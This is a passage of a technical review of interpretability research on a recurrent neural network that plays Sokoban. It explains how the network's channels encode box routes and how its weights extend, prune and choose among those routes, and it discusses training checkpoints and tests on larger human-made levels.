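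In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer on the 32 numbers of $h$ at each square, allowing between 4 and 16 active features. They kept the autoencoders that reproduced over 90% of the variation and inspected the features by eye. Every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel.

The channels were about as accurate as the features or better. For target squares, the F1 score was 97.8% for the channel and 98.0% for the feature. For boxes and targets not yet matched up, it was 92.8% for the channel and 90.7% for the feature. For the agent's next move, the channels scored 5.9 points higher on average than the corresponding features. Linear probes that could combine all the channels did about as well as the single channels.

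The published comparison covers only targets, solved and unsolved squares, and the next move, so it omits the most interesting part of the plan, the routes of boxes several steps ahead. For these routes, the evidence that single channels are the right unit comes from the AUC scores and the edits.

An LSTM's structure may help explain why its channels are so readable. Its gates multiply each channel separately, so keeping one kind of information in one channel lets the network retain or suppress it without affecting the others.

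### How far to trust the labels

The researchers labelled the channels by hand. They watched each one during play, guessed its meaning and tested the guess on other levels or by intervening. This is practical only for a small network. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare the network with GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as this network has. They later automated the labelling to examine other training runs.

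Some of the assignments are debatable. L2H17 marks targets with an F1 of 97.8%, yet the detailed list includes it among the combined path channels, apparently because it also responds weakly to future box positions. Several unlabeled channels have notes such as "some box-left-moves?". The count of 59 path channels depends on how the researchers classified borderline channels.

A regression gives a rough check on the labels as a whole. The researchers predicted each channel from 17 features. Five describe the current board, and the other twelve describe future box moves, future agent moves and the next action, in each of the four directions. They then repeated the regression with the five board features alone. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual activations, in percent:

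| Group | All features | Current board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4 | 20.8 |
| Agent movement, with next action | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Combined path | 48.0 | 23.4 |
| Entity | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| No label | 40.3 | 15.5 |

According to the paper's text, the second column is below 20% for every channel, but the paper's averages contradict this. The main conclusion still holds because including future moves raises the correlation for box channels from 21% to 66%, so these channels contain much more than a description of the board.

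The share of variation that a correlation accounts for is its square, so a correlation of 66% accounts for about 44% of the variation, and one of 48% for only 23%. This description therefore misses more than half of what a typical box channel does. Taufeeque and colleagues call the correlations lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't capture a plan that strengthens gradually, a candidate route that the network later discarded, or the difference between near and distant moves.

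The channel L2H28, which marks "up" as the next move at the agent's square, has a correlation of only 15%, one of the lowest, even though edits to its group of channels work 98.9% of the time. The regression has no feature for the next move at the agent's square alone, so it can't describe what this channel represents.

Adding future moves raises the unlabelled channels' correlation by 25 points, as much as it does for the combined path channels. By this measure, the unlabelled channels also hold a fair amount of information about the plan, although nobody can say what each one does. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. That shows the short-term channels are sufficient to predict the move, but not how the unlabelled channels help to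 shape the plan before then. The researchers say the unlabelled channels seem to matter on harder levels.

### Why the cell state can be both readable and dispensable

One result seems at odds with the probing experiments, since Bush and colleagues read plans from the cell state $c$ and steered their agent by editing it. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average value on the first tick of every move, the solve rate fell by only 21.3%. Doing the same to the forget gate cut it by 2.7%, while doing so to the output $h$, the candidate, the input gate or the output gate left the agent unable to solve any level.

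The two findings are consistent because the plan can pass from one tick to the next by two routes. The forget gate lets part of the old cell state directly into the new one, but the old plan is also in the output $h$, from which the network computes the candidate and all the gates. Without the old cell state, the candidate can still write most of the plan into the new one. A probe will therefore find the plan in the cell state after the last tick, even though the network could have worked without the previous copy. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that $c$ and $h$ look very similar in practice.

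Edits to the cell state work for a related reason. The added vector passes through the forget gate into the next cell state, from there into $h$, and then to the neighbouring squares. The network may not need this route in normal play, but a strong signal can still travel along it, especially when the edit is repeated on every move, as Bush and colleagues did for the squares they wanted the agent to avoid. FAR.AI's probe edits changed both $c$ and $h$, so they hardly need this explanation.

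The 21% figure also applies only to FAR.AI's network. The Cambridge-led group trained a different one, which may rely more on its cell state. Averaging $h$ over many positions produces a state that never occurs in play, so the later ticks start from something meaningless. The agent's complete failure after this averaging therefore doesn't mean that all its ability depends on stored plans. When the researchers erased the path channels' memory but filled the channels with plausible values, the agent still solved a good share of the levels.

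## Weight analysis: how the plan is built, pruned and chosen

After labelling the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights that connect them. For instance, the weights from one "box right" channel to another determine how a planned push on one square changes the plan on neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues had already seen routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and change when blocked, but they saw this through probes, on levels they had built to make it visible. The weights are the same on every level, so finding a mechanism in them that makes routes grow this way would show that the pattern isn't an accident of the chosen levels or the probes.

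FAR.AI's analysis found such a mechanism, at least in outline. The encoder starts short pieces of route, and the recurrent weights lengthen them. Obstacles stop this growth and make blocked pieces shrink. Competing directions on a square suppress each other until one is left. These processes run on every square at once, at each tick.

### Starting from fragments

The encoder's two layers have 4-by-4 kernels and no nonlinear function between or after them. Its channels have no readable meaning, because training could have mixed them in any way as long as the later weights undid the mixing. The researchers could skip these channels because consecutive convolutions with nothing nonlinear between them combine into one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. The two 4-by-4 kernels combine into a 7-by-7 kernel (4 + 4 − 1 = 7), and a gate's 3-by-3 kernel widens it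 to 9-by-9 (7 + 3 − 1 = 9). This combined kernel connects the picture of the board directly to the gate and is exact except near the edges of the board.

These combined kernels are much easier to read. The agent is a green pixel in the picture, boxes are brown and targets are red, so a kernel's colours show which objects it responds to. In the first layer's box channels, a box or the agent activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, while a target activates squares on the opposite side. In a typical "box right" channel, this gives a short piece of route to the right of each box and another to the left of each target, where a box would be just before arriving. Channel L0H17 is also for "right" but starts routes only from boxes and the agent, not from targets.

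The first plan fragments are little more than guesses, because a combined kernel sums one contribution from each square in its view. It can't make a box's effect depend on whether a wall stands in the way. The wall can only add its own negative contribution. This is probably why blocked routes appear early in Bush and colleagues' drawings and disappear a few ticks later.

### Lengthening a route

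Taufeeque and colleagues found two kinds of plan extension kernel among the recurrent weights. *Linear* kernels continue a route in the same direction. If "box right" is active on a square, the forward kernel also activates it on the next square to the right, and the backward kernel activates it on the next square to the left.

*Turn* kernels connect channels for different directions. Suppose the plan is to push a box right from some square. The next push might be down from the square to the right, or the previous push might have been down from the square above. A single kernel from "right" to "down" can mark both squares, so the network doesn't need separate turn kernels for forward and backward growth.

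The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a route tends to go straight and turn only when something blocks it. This suits Sokoban, because the agent has to walk around a box before pushing it in a new direction.

The following example uses made-up rules to illustrate the process, and not the learned weights. A box is on square 1 of a straight corridor, and the target T is on square 10. The box needs nine pushes to the right, one from each of squares 1 to 9. The encoder marks the first and last of these pushes, and each tick then adds an arrow to both pieces:

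```
square    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10
start     → . . . . . . . → T
tick 1    → → . . . . . → → T
tick 2    → → → . . . → → → T
tick 3    → → → → . → → → → T
tick 4    → → → → → → → → → T
```

The two pieces meet on square 5 at the fourth tick. If the route grew only from the box, it would need eight ticks to reach square 9.

The real network can work faster because all three layers have path channels. A route can grow by one square per layer update, so by up to three squares per tick, and at that speed the two pieces would meet during the second tick. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this is one reason the network has several channels for each direction.

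They report that activations on a 20-by-20 level spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four "steps". The image they cite comes from the fourth tick, so they probably mean ticks. The activations would then spread about two squares per tick, including the few squares the encoder supplies immediately. In the network Bush and colleagues studied, each thinking step of three ticks let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor. Neither network seems to reach the limit of three squares per tick.

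Anokhin and colleagues found further evidence that plans need several updates in a row, using agents that run through their layers only once per move. They applied the same kind of probe as the Cambridge-led group to two agents, one with two layers and one with four. At first, the probe could decode more of the agent's future movements from the four-layer network. The two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two agents performed almost equally well. The researchers had set both probes to the same precision of about 93%, so the early difference can't be explained by one probe predicting more freely alone. We would expect this difference if a plan takes a certain number of updates to build, whether these happen within one move or over several. However, the comparison involves only two networks and covers the agent's movements, not the routes of boxes.

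The plan extension kernels are less regular than this description suggests. The clear patterns that Taufeeque and colleagues show are averages over many kernels. They also plotted the individual kernels between "box down" channels, and report that many have the ideal pattern but most do not. Each channel adds up the contributions of all its input channels, so irregular kernels can still lengthen routes reliably when they act together. But the averages hide whatever else these kernels do, and the explanation leaves that out.

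### Stopping at obstacles

An extension kernel only shifts activations to the next square, so by itself it would extend a route through walls and past targets. Negative contributions from the encoder and the entity channels prevent this.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced a finished route to the right from the first layer to the second. The first layer stores the route in L0H17, and extension kernels carry it to L1H13 in the second layer. The kernels also add activation past both ends of the route, around the box and on the target. The encoder and the first layer's target channels cancel this excess with negative contributions in the same places.

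### Backing out of a dead end

A route is complete when it stops at a target. If it stops at a wall instead, the network has to remove it to make room for another. It does this with the same extension kernels, which multiply the activation of a neighbouring square by a weight and add the result. Suppose the weight is 0.8 and a square on the route has an activation of 0.7. If the next square has an activation of 1, the kernel adds 0.8 and strengthens the route. If the next square has an activation of −1, the kernel subtracts 0.8, which leaves −0.1. Because the square is now negative too, it starts to weaken the square behind it.

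To follow this in the corridor, put a wall (#) on square 5. Also make openings above and below square 2, so that the agent can stand above the box there and push it down. These are still illustrative rules. The piece that starts at the box grows as before for three ticks. At the fourth, it spills onto the wall and becomes negative there. The negative signal (−) then moves back by one square per tick:

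```
square    1 2 3 4 5
tick 3    → → → → #
tick 4    → → → → −
tick 5    → → → − −
tick 6    → → − − −
tick 7    → ↓ − − −
```

At the seventh tick, the negative signal removes the right arrow from square 2. A turn kernel had been adding to "down" on that square since the route first reached it, but too weakly to override "right". Now "down" can take over, and the route continues through the opening. In this simplified version, the signal goes no further because square 2 is again part of a growing route. On the other side of the wall, the piece that started at the target shrinks back towards the target until it also reaches an opening.

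A wall can turn a positive signal into a negative one because the output gate in FAR.AI's network can be negative. When a route extends onto a wall square, the cell state there becomes positive, but the output gate is strongly negative, so the channel's output is negative. A network with DeepMind's design could prune routes in the same overall way, but its output gate can't go below zero, so it would have to make the cell state itself negative.

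### Two tests of the wall signal

Taufeeque and colleagues studied real backtracking on a 20-by-20 level. The network's final part fits only one, smaller board size, so they replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next action.

On this level, a route grows backwards from the target until it reaches a junction, D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. Because the route grows backwards, a step up means the box will later move down, and a step left means it will later move right. The linear kernel is stronger, so the route continues upwards in the "box down" channels. It hits a wall at D2, turns left in the "box right" channel L2H9, and hits a second wall at D3.

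The output gate at D3 is strongly negative, and the negative signal spreads back from D3 towards D2. This weakens "box down" at D1 and lets "box right" become active there. The new route then grows until it joins the piece coming from the box. In the images in Taufeeque and colleagues' slides, L2H9 contains the blocked route on the agent's sixth move and the corrected one on its tenth, so the correction takes about four moves, or twelve ticks.

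The forward kernels shrink the route back from D3, because it grew backwards and has to shrink in the opposite direction. Likewise, the backward kernels shrink a piece that grew forwards from a box. Because the network has both kinds of kernel, it can correct a route from either end.

To test whether the negative signal causes the retreat, the researchers changed the sign of the activations on the wall squares near D3 so that they were always positive. The route no longer retreated, and the network planned to push the box straight through the wall. Without the edit, the same network planned a correct route on the same board. This is strong evidence that the negative signal causes the retreat on this level.

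The researchers then tried the edit on transitions from 512 levels where the activation of a planned move dropped by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative in the same kind of channel. They made the negative neighbour positive and counted a success if the planned move no longer weakened. The edit succeeded in 85.1% ± 5.0 of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% ± 3.3 in the short-term channels.

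Taufeeque and colleagues explain the difference by noting that negative activations in short-term channels also help the agent choose between directions and avoid deadlocks. A planned move may therefore weaken in those channels for reasons unrelated to a dead end. They expect that excluding such cases would raise the success rate, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

Making a negative neighbour positive both removes the signal that weakens the route and adds one that strengthens it, so some of the planned moves may have survived because of the added signal. Setting the neighbour to zero would separate the two effects. The result does show that the sign of a neighbouring square often decides whether a planned move survives, on far more levels than the one the researchers examined in detail. It doesn't show what share of all abandoned routes the network abandons because of a negative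 neighbour, since the researchers selected moments when one was already present.

A simpler network from the same line of research also removes dead ends by spreading negative values. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that FAR.AI trained in February 2023 to mark the path through 9-by-9 mazes and then ran on a 33-by-33 maze. These mazes have only one path between any two squares. The network seems to mark every dead end as negative and the start and goal as positive, and to spread both values along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading stops until all branches but one have filled, then continues along the last branch with a positive value if any of the filled branches was positive. This is a known method called dead-end filling.

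The maze network can start pruning at every dead end immediately, whether or not a route leads there. In the Sokoban network's worked example, a route has to grow into the dead end before the negative signal forces it back, which is closer to trying an option and giving it up. The account of the maze algorithm is also less certain, because it is based on pictures of the network's output and not on its weights or on interventions.

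### Choosing one direction

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can take two equally long routes, either down and then right or right and then down. Fragments of both routes appear in the plan by the second tick. By the sixth tick, at the end of the agent's second move, the plan has only "down" on the box's square.

The weights between the short-term box channels explain this. On average, each direction strengthens itself and subtracts from the other three on the same square. A sigmoid function, which squashes values to between 0 and 1, then helps push the strongest direction up and the others towards zero. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so the network can keep a later move on the same square without suppressing it.

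A small calculation shows how a slight advantage becomes decisive. Again, the numbers are an illustration and not the learned weights. Let $x$ be the activation for "down" and $y$ the activation for "right", and update both at the same time by

$$x' = 1.2x - 0.5y, \qquad y' = 1.2y - 0.5x,$$

replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Start with $x = 0.60$ and $y = 0.55$. The first update gives $x' = 0.72 - 0.275 = 0.445$ and $y' = 0.66 - 0.30 = 0.36$. The last two columns of the table show the same start without the subtraction, so that each value is only multiplied by 1.2:

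| Update | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.360 | 0.720 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.210 | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 0.074 | 1 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With inhibition, each update multiplies the difference between the "down" and "right" activations by 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 and their sum by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, until one of them reaches a limit. Both activations therefore fall at first, while the gap between them widens. "Right" reaches zero at the fourth update. After that, "down" is no longer inhibited and grows by 20% per update until it reaches 1 at the tenth.

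If both started at exactly 0.60, they would shrink together and neither would win. This doesn't happen in the real network because the directions have different weights onto themselves. The weight is larger for "down" than for "right", which breaks the tie on the level with two equal routes.

To test this mechanism, the researchers set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero on this level. Both routes then stayed active, as the last two columns of the table show, which confirms that the connections between directions remove the losing route. However, the test covers only one specially built level, and it doesn't measure how many more levels the agent would fail with those weights at zero.

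The competition is between directions on a single square, so it cannot explain every change of plan. Bush and colleagues showed plans that sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. If the boxes approach the target from different sides, their last pushes start from different squares, so the two routes need not compete on any square. Another mechanism must resolve such conflicts, perhaps one involving the unlabelled channels.

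### Deleting moves after the agent makes them

After a push, the encoder's response to the new board cancels the move the agent has just made. The 9-by-9 kernels for the path channels do this with filters that respond to the agent, the boxes or the targets, often with the opposite sign to a planned move.

The same negative signal also keeps the old move from returning. In the corridor, suppose the agent has pushed the box from square 1 to square 2. Square 2 still has a right arrow, so the backward linear kernel adds to "right" on square 1, as it did when the route was forming. But the agent is now on square 1, and the encoder's negative contribution there stops the route from extending back to that square. The same signal therefore deletes finished moves and keeps routes from running past their ends.

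As a result, the network doesn't need to track how far it has got in the plan. The box's current position determines which arrow applies next. This fits Bush and colleagues' finding that probes could hardly decode a numbered list of upcoming actions from the hidden state.

### Part of a transition model

Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it has a transition model, which gives the states each action leads to. The extension kernels are their main candidate for this model.

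The kernels encode how boxes move. When the agent pushes a box to the right, the box moves one square to the right, and the linear kernel for "right" shifts activations by the same amount. The kernels for the other three directions encode the corresponding shifts. Turn kernels allow a push in one direction to follow a push in another, and the stopping signals rule out pushes into walls. By applying these weights repeatedly, the network computes where a series of pushes could take a box while the real box stays where it is. Convolution makes it easy to pass information to a neighbouring square, but the design doesn't link particular channels to particular directions, so the network had to learn those links in training.

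A full transition model of Sokoban would also need to account for the rest of the board, because the positions of the agent and every box affect which pushes are possible, and each push changes the board for the next one. FAR.AI's network plans for each box separately and does not represent whole future boards. Its extension kernels do not check whether the agent can reach the square it would have to push from.

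Another part of the network must handle at least some of these cases. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the plan after the first tick requires the agent to push a box left from a square it can't reach. By the next tick, the plan has begun to change to a longer route. No wall blocks the box's own path in such a case, so the signal that spreads back from walls is not enough to explain the correction.

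The deletion of finished moves is weak evidence for an internal transition model, though Taufeeque and colleagues take it as further support. The network deletes a move only after it has seen the new board, whereas a transition model has to predict how the board will change. The extension kernels are much better evidence, since they add squares to a route before any box has moved.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as forming a transition model in the earlier version of the paper. In the published abstract, they write only that the kernels represent part of one, which is more accurate.

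### What the weights have not explained

The analysis explains how the network builds a route for one box much better than it explains how the network coordinates several. How the network decides when to leave one box and move another is still unknown, so the known mechanisms are not enough to predict whether the agent will solve a difficult level.

Routes also grow more selectively than the extension kernels alone can explain. They tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every open direction, but only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Some of the unlabelled channels may guide this growth. The researchers call them heuristics, which describes their suspected role, not a mechanism.

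One could test a complete explanation by writing it as a separate algorithm and checking that it makes the same decisions as the network. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to spell out the network's causal structure in this way, and also tried automated methods for finding the important connections, but they report that none of these worked well on this network. The interventions therefore confirm individual mechanisms, but no test of this kind has confirmed the whole explanation.

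Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as slightly altering an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square, sometimes make the network switch to a different plan, regardless of which plan is better. The known mechanisms may partly explain this. The encoder's kernels for box channels also respond to the agent, so moving the agent changes the starting activations of the routes. The competition between directions then magnifies small differences. In the calculation above, raising the starting activation for "right" from 0.55 to 0.65 would have made it win. This could explain a switch between two nearly equal routes, but it is less convincing when the network chooses a clearly worse route.

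## Training records: when planning appears and whether it recurs

The mechanisms described so far were found in fully trained networks, but both later groups also tested checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. These tests can show when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time, when readable plans appeared, and when the weights used to choose between routes developed. If extra thinking time helps the agent solve more levels by improving its plan, it should help little before the agent has a plan.

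### The planning effect over two billion steps

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran checkpoints of their agent with zero and eight thinking steps, and measured the planning effect as the difference in success rates. Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million steps, about 3.5% of training, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. It then slowly declined on medium levels but lasted on hard ones, where the first version of the paper describes it as still strengthening and the 2025 revision describes it as stable.

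The agent's ordinary play, without thinking steps, went on improving for much longer:

| Training steps | Unfiltered test levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The agent already benefited from extra time when it still failed about half of the medium levels. The remaining 1.9 billion training steps mostly improved its performance without extra time.

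Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the decline on medium levels occurs because the agent's rules of thumb improve during training, so it needs to think on fewer levels, and because it gets better at choosing when to pace. An agent that already paces on the right levels gains less from thinking steps added at the start. Counting cycles at successive checkpoints could test this by showing whether pacing becomes more concentrated on levels where extra time helps.

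A simpler reason may be that the agent had fewer failures left for thinking steps to fix. Without those steps, it failed 52.1% of medium levels 100 million steps into training and 23.4% at the end. If thinking steps had always fixed the same share of failures, the planning effect would have more than halved over that period, even if the agent had learned nothing about when to pace. The finished agent still fails 57.2% of hard levels, which leaves much more room for improvement.

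The researchers also suggest that training reinforces the planning effect on harder levels and discourages it on easier ones. If so, it does this indirectly, because training never included forced thinking steps and so could not reward or penalize the effect itself. It could only change how the agent plays normally, including how much it paces. The agent trained only on unfiltered levels, so any pressure to plan on harder levels came from the hard levels in that set.

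### Readable plans and thinking time

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of their agent's 250 million training steps. They trained new 1×1 probes on each checkpoint for the agent's moves and the box pushes, because the agent plays very differently after two million training steps than after forty million. They also gave each checkpoint five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels and counted how many more levels it solved.

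Probe F1 scores and the gain from thinking time rose together for all three layers, and checkpoints with low scores gained little. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent benefits reliably from extra time only once its plan representations are sufficiently developed. Those representations mostly formed early, but at 50 million steps the F1 scores were still somewhat below those of the finished agent.

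This result would have counted against the planning explanation if the agent had benefited from thinking time long before the probes could decode a plan, because something other than that plan would have had to produce the benefit.

However, almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so any two of its abilities are likely to rise together even if neither causes the other. Better general knowledge of Sokoban could have raised both measures separately. The 50 checkpoints also come from a single run, and neighbouring ones are nearly the same network, so they provide much less evidence than 50 separate agents would.

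Part of the rise in F1 could also reflect more regular behaviour rather than a better plan. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and no probe can predict random moves well, whatever the network represents. As the agent learns to play purposefully, its future behaviour becomes easier to predict.

The count of extra levels is also generous because it includes gains but not losses. In their appendix, Bush and colleagues describe counting levels that the agent failed without thinking steps and solved with five, which leaves out levels that it solved without them and failed with them. In FAR.AI's finished network, such losses cancelled about a third of the gains. A count of gains alone will tend to rise with skill, because an agent that solves about half the levels can gain or lose many by chance, while one that solves almost nothing can't.

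Another of their comparisons measured how much each checkpoint's F1 score improved between the first and last of the 15 ticks in five thinking steps. Checkpoints that improved their plans more also solved more extra levels. General skill could still explain this, but less easily, because the comparison measures change in the plan within a few ticks rather than its overall quality. The editing experiments described earlier are stronger evidence that the plan matters. The checkpoints also show that the plan and the benefit appeared in the same part of training.

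### When the directions began to compete

Taufeeque and colleagues used FAR.AI's checkpoints to date part of the mechanism itself, the mutual inhibition that leaves a box with one direction on a square. They averaged the weights that connect each short-term box channel to channels for the same direction, which gives a number *self*, and to channels for other directions, which gives *cross*. They then combined the two into an index:

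$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}.$$

In a winner-takes-all mechanism, *self* is positive and *cross* is negative. Near the end of training the two have sizes of about 0.5 and 0.2, so the index is

$$\frac{0.5 - (-0.2)}{0.5 + 0.2} = +1.$$

For a negative case, take made-up values of −0.01 for *self* and 0.03 for *cross*, so that each direction slightly weakens itself and strengthens the others:

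$$\frac{-0.01 - 0.03}{0.01 + 0.03} = -1.$$

During the first 10 million steps, both averages were close to zero and the index was about −1. Between 10 and 19 million steps, *self* became positive and *cross* became negative. The index reached +1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. After that, the weights kept growing, but their signs stayed the same.

The swing from −1 to +1 overstates the change in the weights. The index is exactly +1 or −1 whenever *self* and *cross* have opposite signs, however small they are, and falls in between only when the signs agree (for example, 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.5). The early weights were so close to zero that they would have had little effect, so the −1 doesn't mean that the network had a working mechanism of the opposite kind. The +1 at 19 million steps means only that the weights had the right signs. They may still have been too weak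 to remove a losing route.

Taufeeque and colleagues write that the plan extension kernels and the winner-takes-all weights emerged in distinct phases, but they give dates only for the index. The two may also be hard to separate with this index, because linear extension kernels, too, connect a direction to itself. If *self* averages all nine weights of each kernel and not just the central one, it would also rise as the network learned to lengthen routes.

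### Can the dates be compared?

The index reached +1 at 19 million steps, and most of the planning effect was present by 70 million. Both dates come from FAR.AI, apparently from the same run. They don't establish that the network learned to choose between routes before it began to benefit from time to do so, though that order is plausible. The first date marks a change of sign, while the second marks when an effect had become large, so the planning effect may have started well before 70 million steps, and the inhibition may have become strong enough to matter well after 19 million. Researchers could test the connection by setting the inhibiting weights to zero at checkpoints in this period and measuring how much of the planning effect disappears.

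It is harder to compare when planning appeared across the two groups' agents. Fifty million steps was a fifth of the Cambridge-led group's training but only 2.5% of FAR.AI's. The same number of steps also involved different amounts of learning, because FAR.AI's program collected 5,120 steps of play for each round of training, while the Cambridge-led group used batches of 16, apparently stretches of 20 steps each, or 320 steps. The agents' inputs also differed, and FAR.AI measured the benefit of eight thinking steps, while the Cambridge-led group measured the benefit of five.

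A success rate on the same levels would be a better measure of training progress than the number of steps. Without one, we can say only that in both runs the signs of planning developed mainly during the first 50 to 70 million steps, while the agents were still learning quickly.

### Reproducing the 2019 agent

These dates also depend on how repeatable the training is, and DeepMind's results have been hard to reproduce. Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC as a baseline for Thinker and plotted it next to the curve from the 2019 paper. According to Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, this was a decent replication, but it learned considerably more slowly and peaked at a lower success rate. The gap seems to have been large. The original DRC had reached 93% after 50 million steps, while Chung and colleagues report a limit of 45% for the other baselines, which presumably include their own DRC.

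FAR.AI had more time for the replication because it wasn't also developing a new training method. The team asked two of the DeepMind researchers many questions about their setup, then trained five networks of each design from different random starting weights. DRC(3,3) and the ResNet matched their 2019 learning curves, but DRC(1,1) did not. Success rates fluctuated during training and differed widely between runs. FAR.AI left this instability for later work.

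Some of the difficulty may come from details that are easy to miss. For instance, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues stress that the training program must not normalize the advantages, which are the differences $g_t - v_t$ between return and value estimate, although many reinforcement learning programs do so within each batch. FAR.AI also averaged the loss over steps, whereas the original program summed it, and had to divide several other settings by 640 to compensate.

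Training is so uneven that signs of planning could easily appear millions of steps earlier or later in another run. Neither group has published a comparison of when these signs appear across several runs.

### The same structure in four more networks

Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the finished structure recurs in four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. Each network has 96 channels, which would have taken a long time to label by hand, so they automated the labelling. For every channel, their program calculated how well the activations predict box or agent moves in each direction, trying different offsets from the board and both signs. It labelled a channel if the AUC was above 95%. A channel counted as long-term if it predicted moves 10 to 50 steps ahead and did better at 50 steps than at the next move, and as short-term in the opposite case.

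On the original network, where they could compare the results with their hand labels, the program found the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. It also found three of the four grid-next-action channels and all four pooled ones. The table gives the number of movement channels in each network:

| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by hand | 20 | 10 | 22 | 8 |
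| Original, automatic | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 |

On average, the program found about 27 box channels and 7 agent channels per network. The counts are fairly similar across networks, but they shouldn't be taken as the true numbers. In the original network, the program found 50% more box channels than the researchers had, and missed some of the agent and long-term channels. Some of the extra box channels may be channels the researchers labelled as combined path channels, since a channel that responds to several directions can still predict one of them well. Nobody has labelled the channels in the other four networks by hand, so the program's accuracy there is unknown.

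The weights give better evidence that the networks learned the same method. When Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernels between box channels, they found the same kind of extension kernel in every network, with large weights in the direction of the route and weights near zero elsewhere. The program chose the channels only by what they predict, not by how they are connected, so the labelling did not force this pattern to appear. As in the original network, though, the averages can hide many irregular kernels.

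All five networks have the same design and, as far as the published description goes, the same training setup. The check therefore shows that the structure doesn't depend on lucky starting weights, but not that other training settings would produce it. The network that Bush and colleagues trained separately adds only a little evidence on this point, because they studied it with probes and not through its weights.

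It is less certain that every network has the winner-takes-all pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the appendix that "most" networks show it, but they attribute it to all of them in the accompanying figure caption and report it in all four additional networks in the main text. The difference may come from how strictly they define the pattern. In the passage with "most", connections between different directions only have to be negative or weaker than those within a direction. A weak positive connection would fit that description without inhibiting anything, so a network with such connections would need some other way to drop the losing route.

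## Stress tests: larger boards and levels that defeat the agent

The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes. Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should generalize to new situations fairly easily, because it can work out a solution for the position it faces. Their seven-box test added boxes but kept the board the same size. FAR.AI later ran its network on boards up to 40 squares wide, and the Cambridge-led group altered boards in ways that never happen in the game.

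### Replacing the final layers

Only the final part of the network ties it to one board size. That part has separate weights for each of the 3,200 numbers in the flattened grid, so a larger board would produce numbers that have no weights. Taufeeque and colleagues kept the convolutional layers unchanged and replaced the final part.

The replacement makes use of the channels that signal the next move on every square by the last tick. For each of the four moves, a linear probe reads the last layer's 32 outputs at a square and gives that move a score. The scores from all the squares are then combined into

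$$s_a = 1.21\,\text{mean}_a - 0.06\,\text{max}_a + 0.21\,\text{share}_a + b_a.$$

Here $\text{mean}_a$ and $\text{max}_a$ are the average and highest scores for move $a$ over all squares of the board, $\text{share}_a$ is the proportion of squares where the move's score is positive, and $b_a$ is a constant for that move. The researchers fitted the three weights and four constants on 3,000 training levels. The average matters most, and it works for any number of squares.

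The new final part has 135 parameters, compared with about 0.8 million in the original. Its moves matched the original's on 83% of steps in the levels used for fitting and 77.9% in medium validation levels. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, but most of the differences must be harmless, such as taking another path to the same box. If every different move ruined the level, the agent would complete a 30-move solution less than once in a thousand attempts, and it does far better than that. Some of the failures on larger boards may still come from the replacement rather than the layers that plan.

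### Levels made by people

The researchers tested the modified network on 23 collections of human-made levels from a Sokoban website. They allowed it 1,000 steps on large levels instead of the usual 120.

| Board size | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 squares in both dimensions | 484 | 64 (13%) |
| More than 10 squares in one dimension | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| At most 10 squares in both dimensions | 486 | 221 (45%) |

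The agent failed more than half of the levels that were no larger than its training boards, so size is only part of the difficulty. It generally did worse on collections that people find harder. It solved 87% of the levels in "Dimitri & Yorick", which was made for children, but only 31% in "Microban" and one of the 40 levels in "XSokoban". It solved no levels in six collections, which the researchers also found difficult. One of the six, "Nabokosmos", has no board larger than 10 squares in both dimensions.

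In the breakdown by collection, which has slightly lower totals, the agent without thinking steps solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It solved 56 of the 110 large levels in three fairly easy collections, but only 3 of the 370 in the other twenty. In the three easy collections, it also solved 55 of the 65 other levels.

Larger boards make levels harder for the agent, even within easy collections, but it can still solve some of them. The largest boards it solved measured 14 by 27 and 18 by 21, each with 378 squares, nearly four times as many as a training board.

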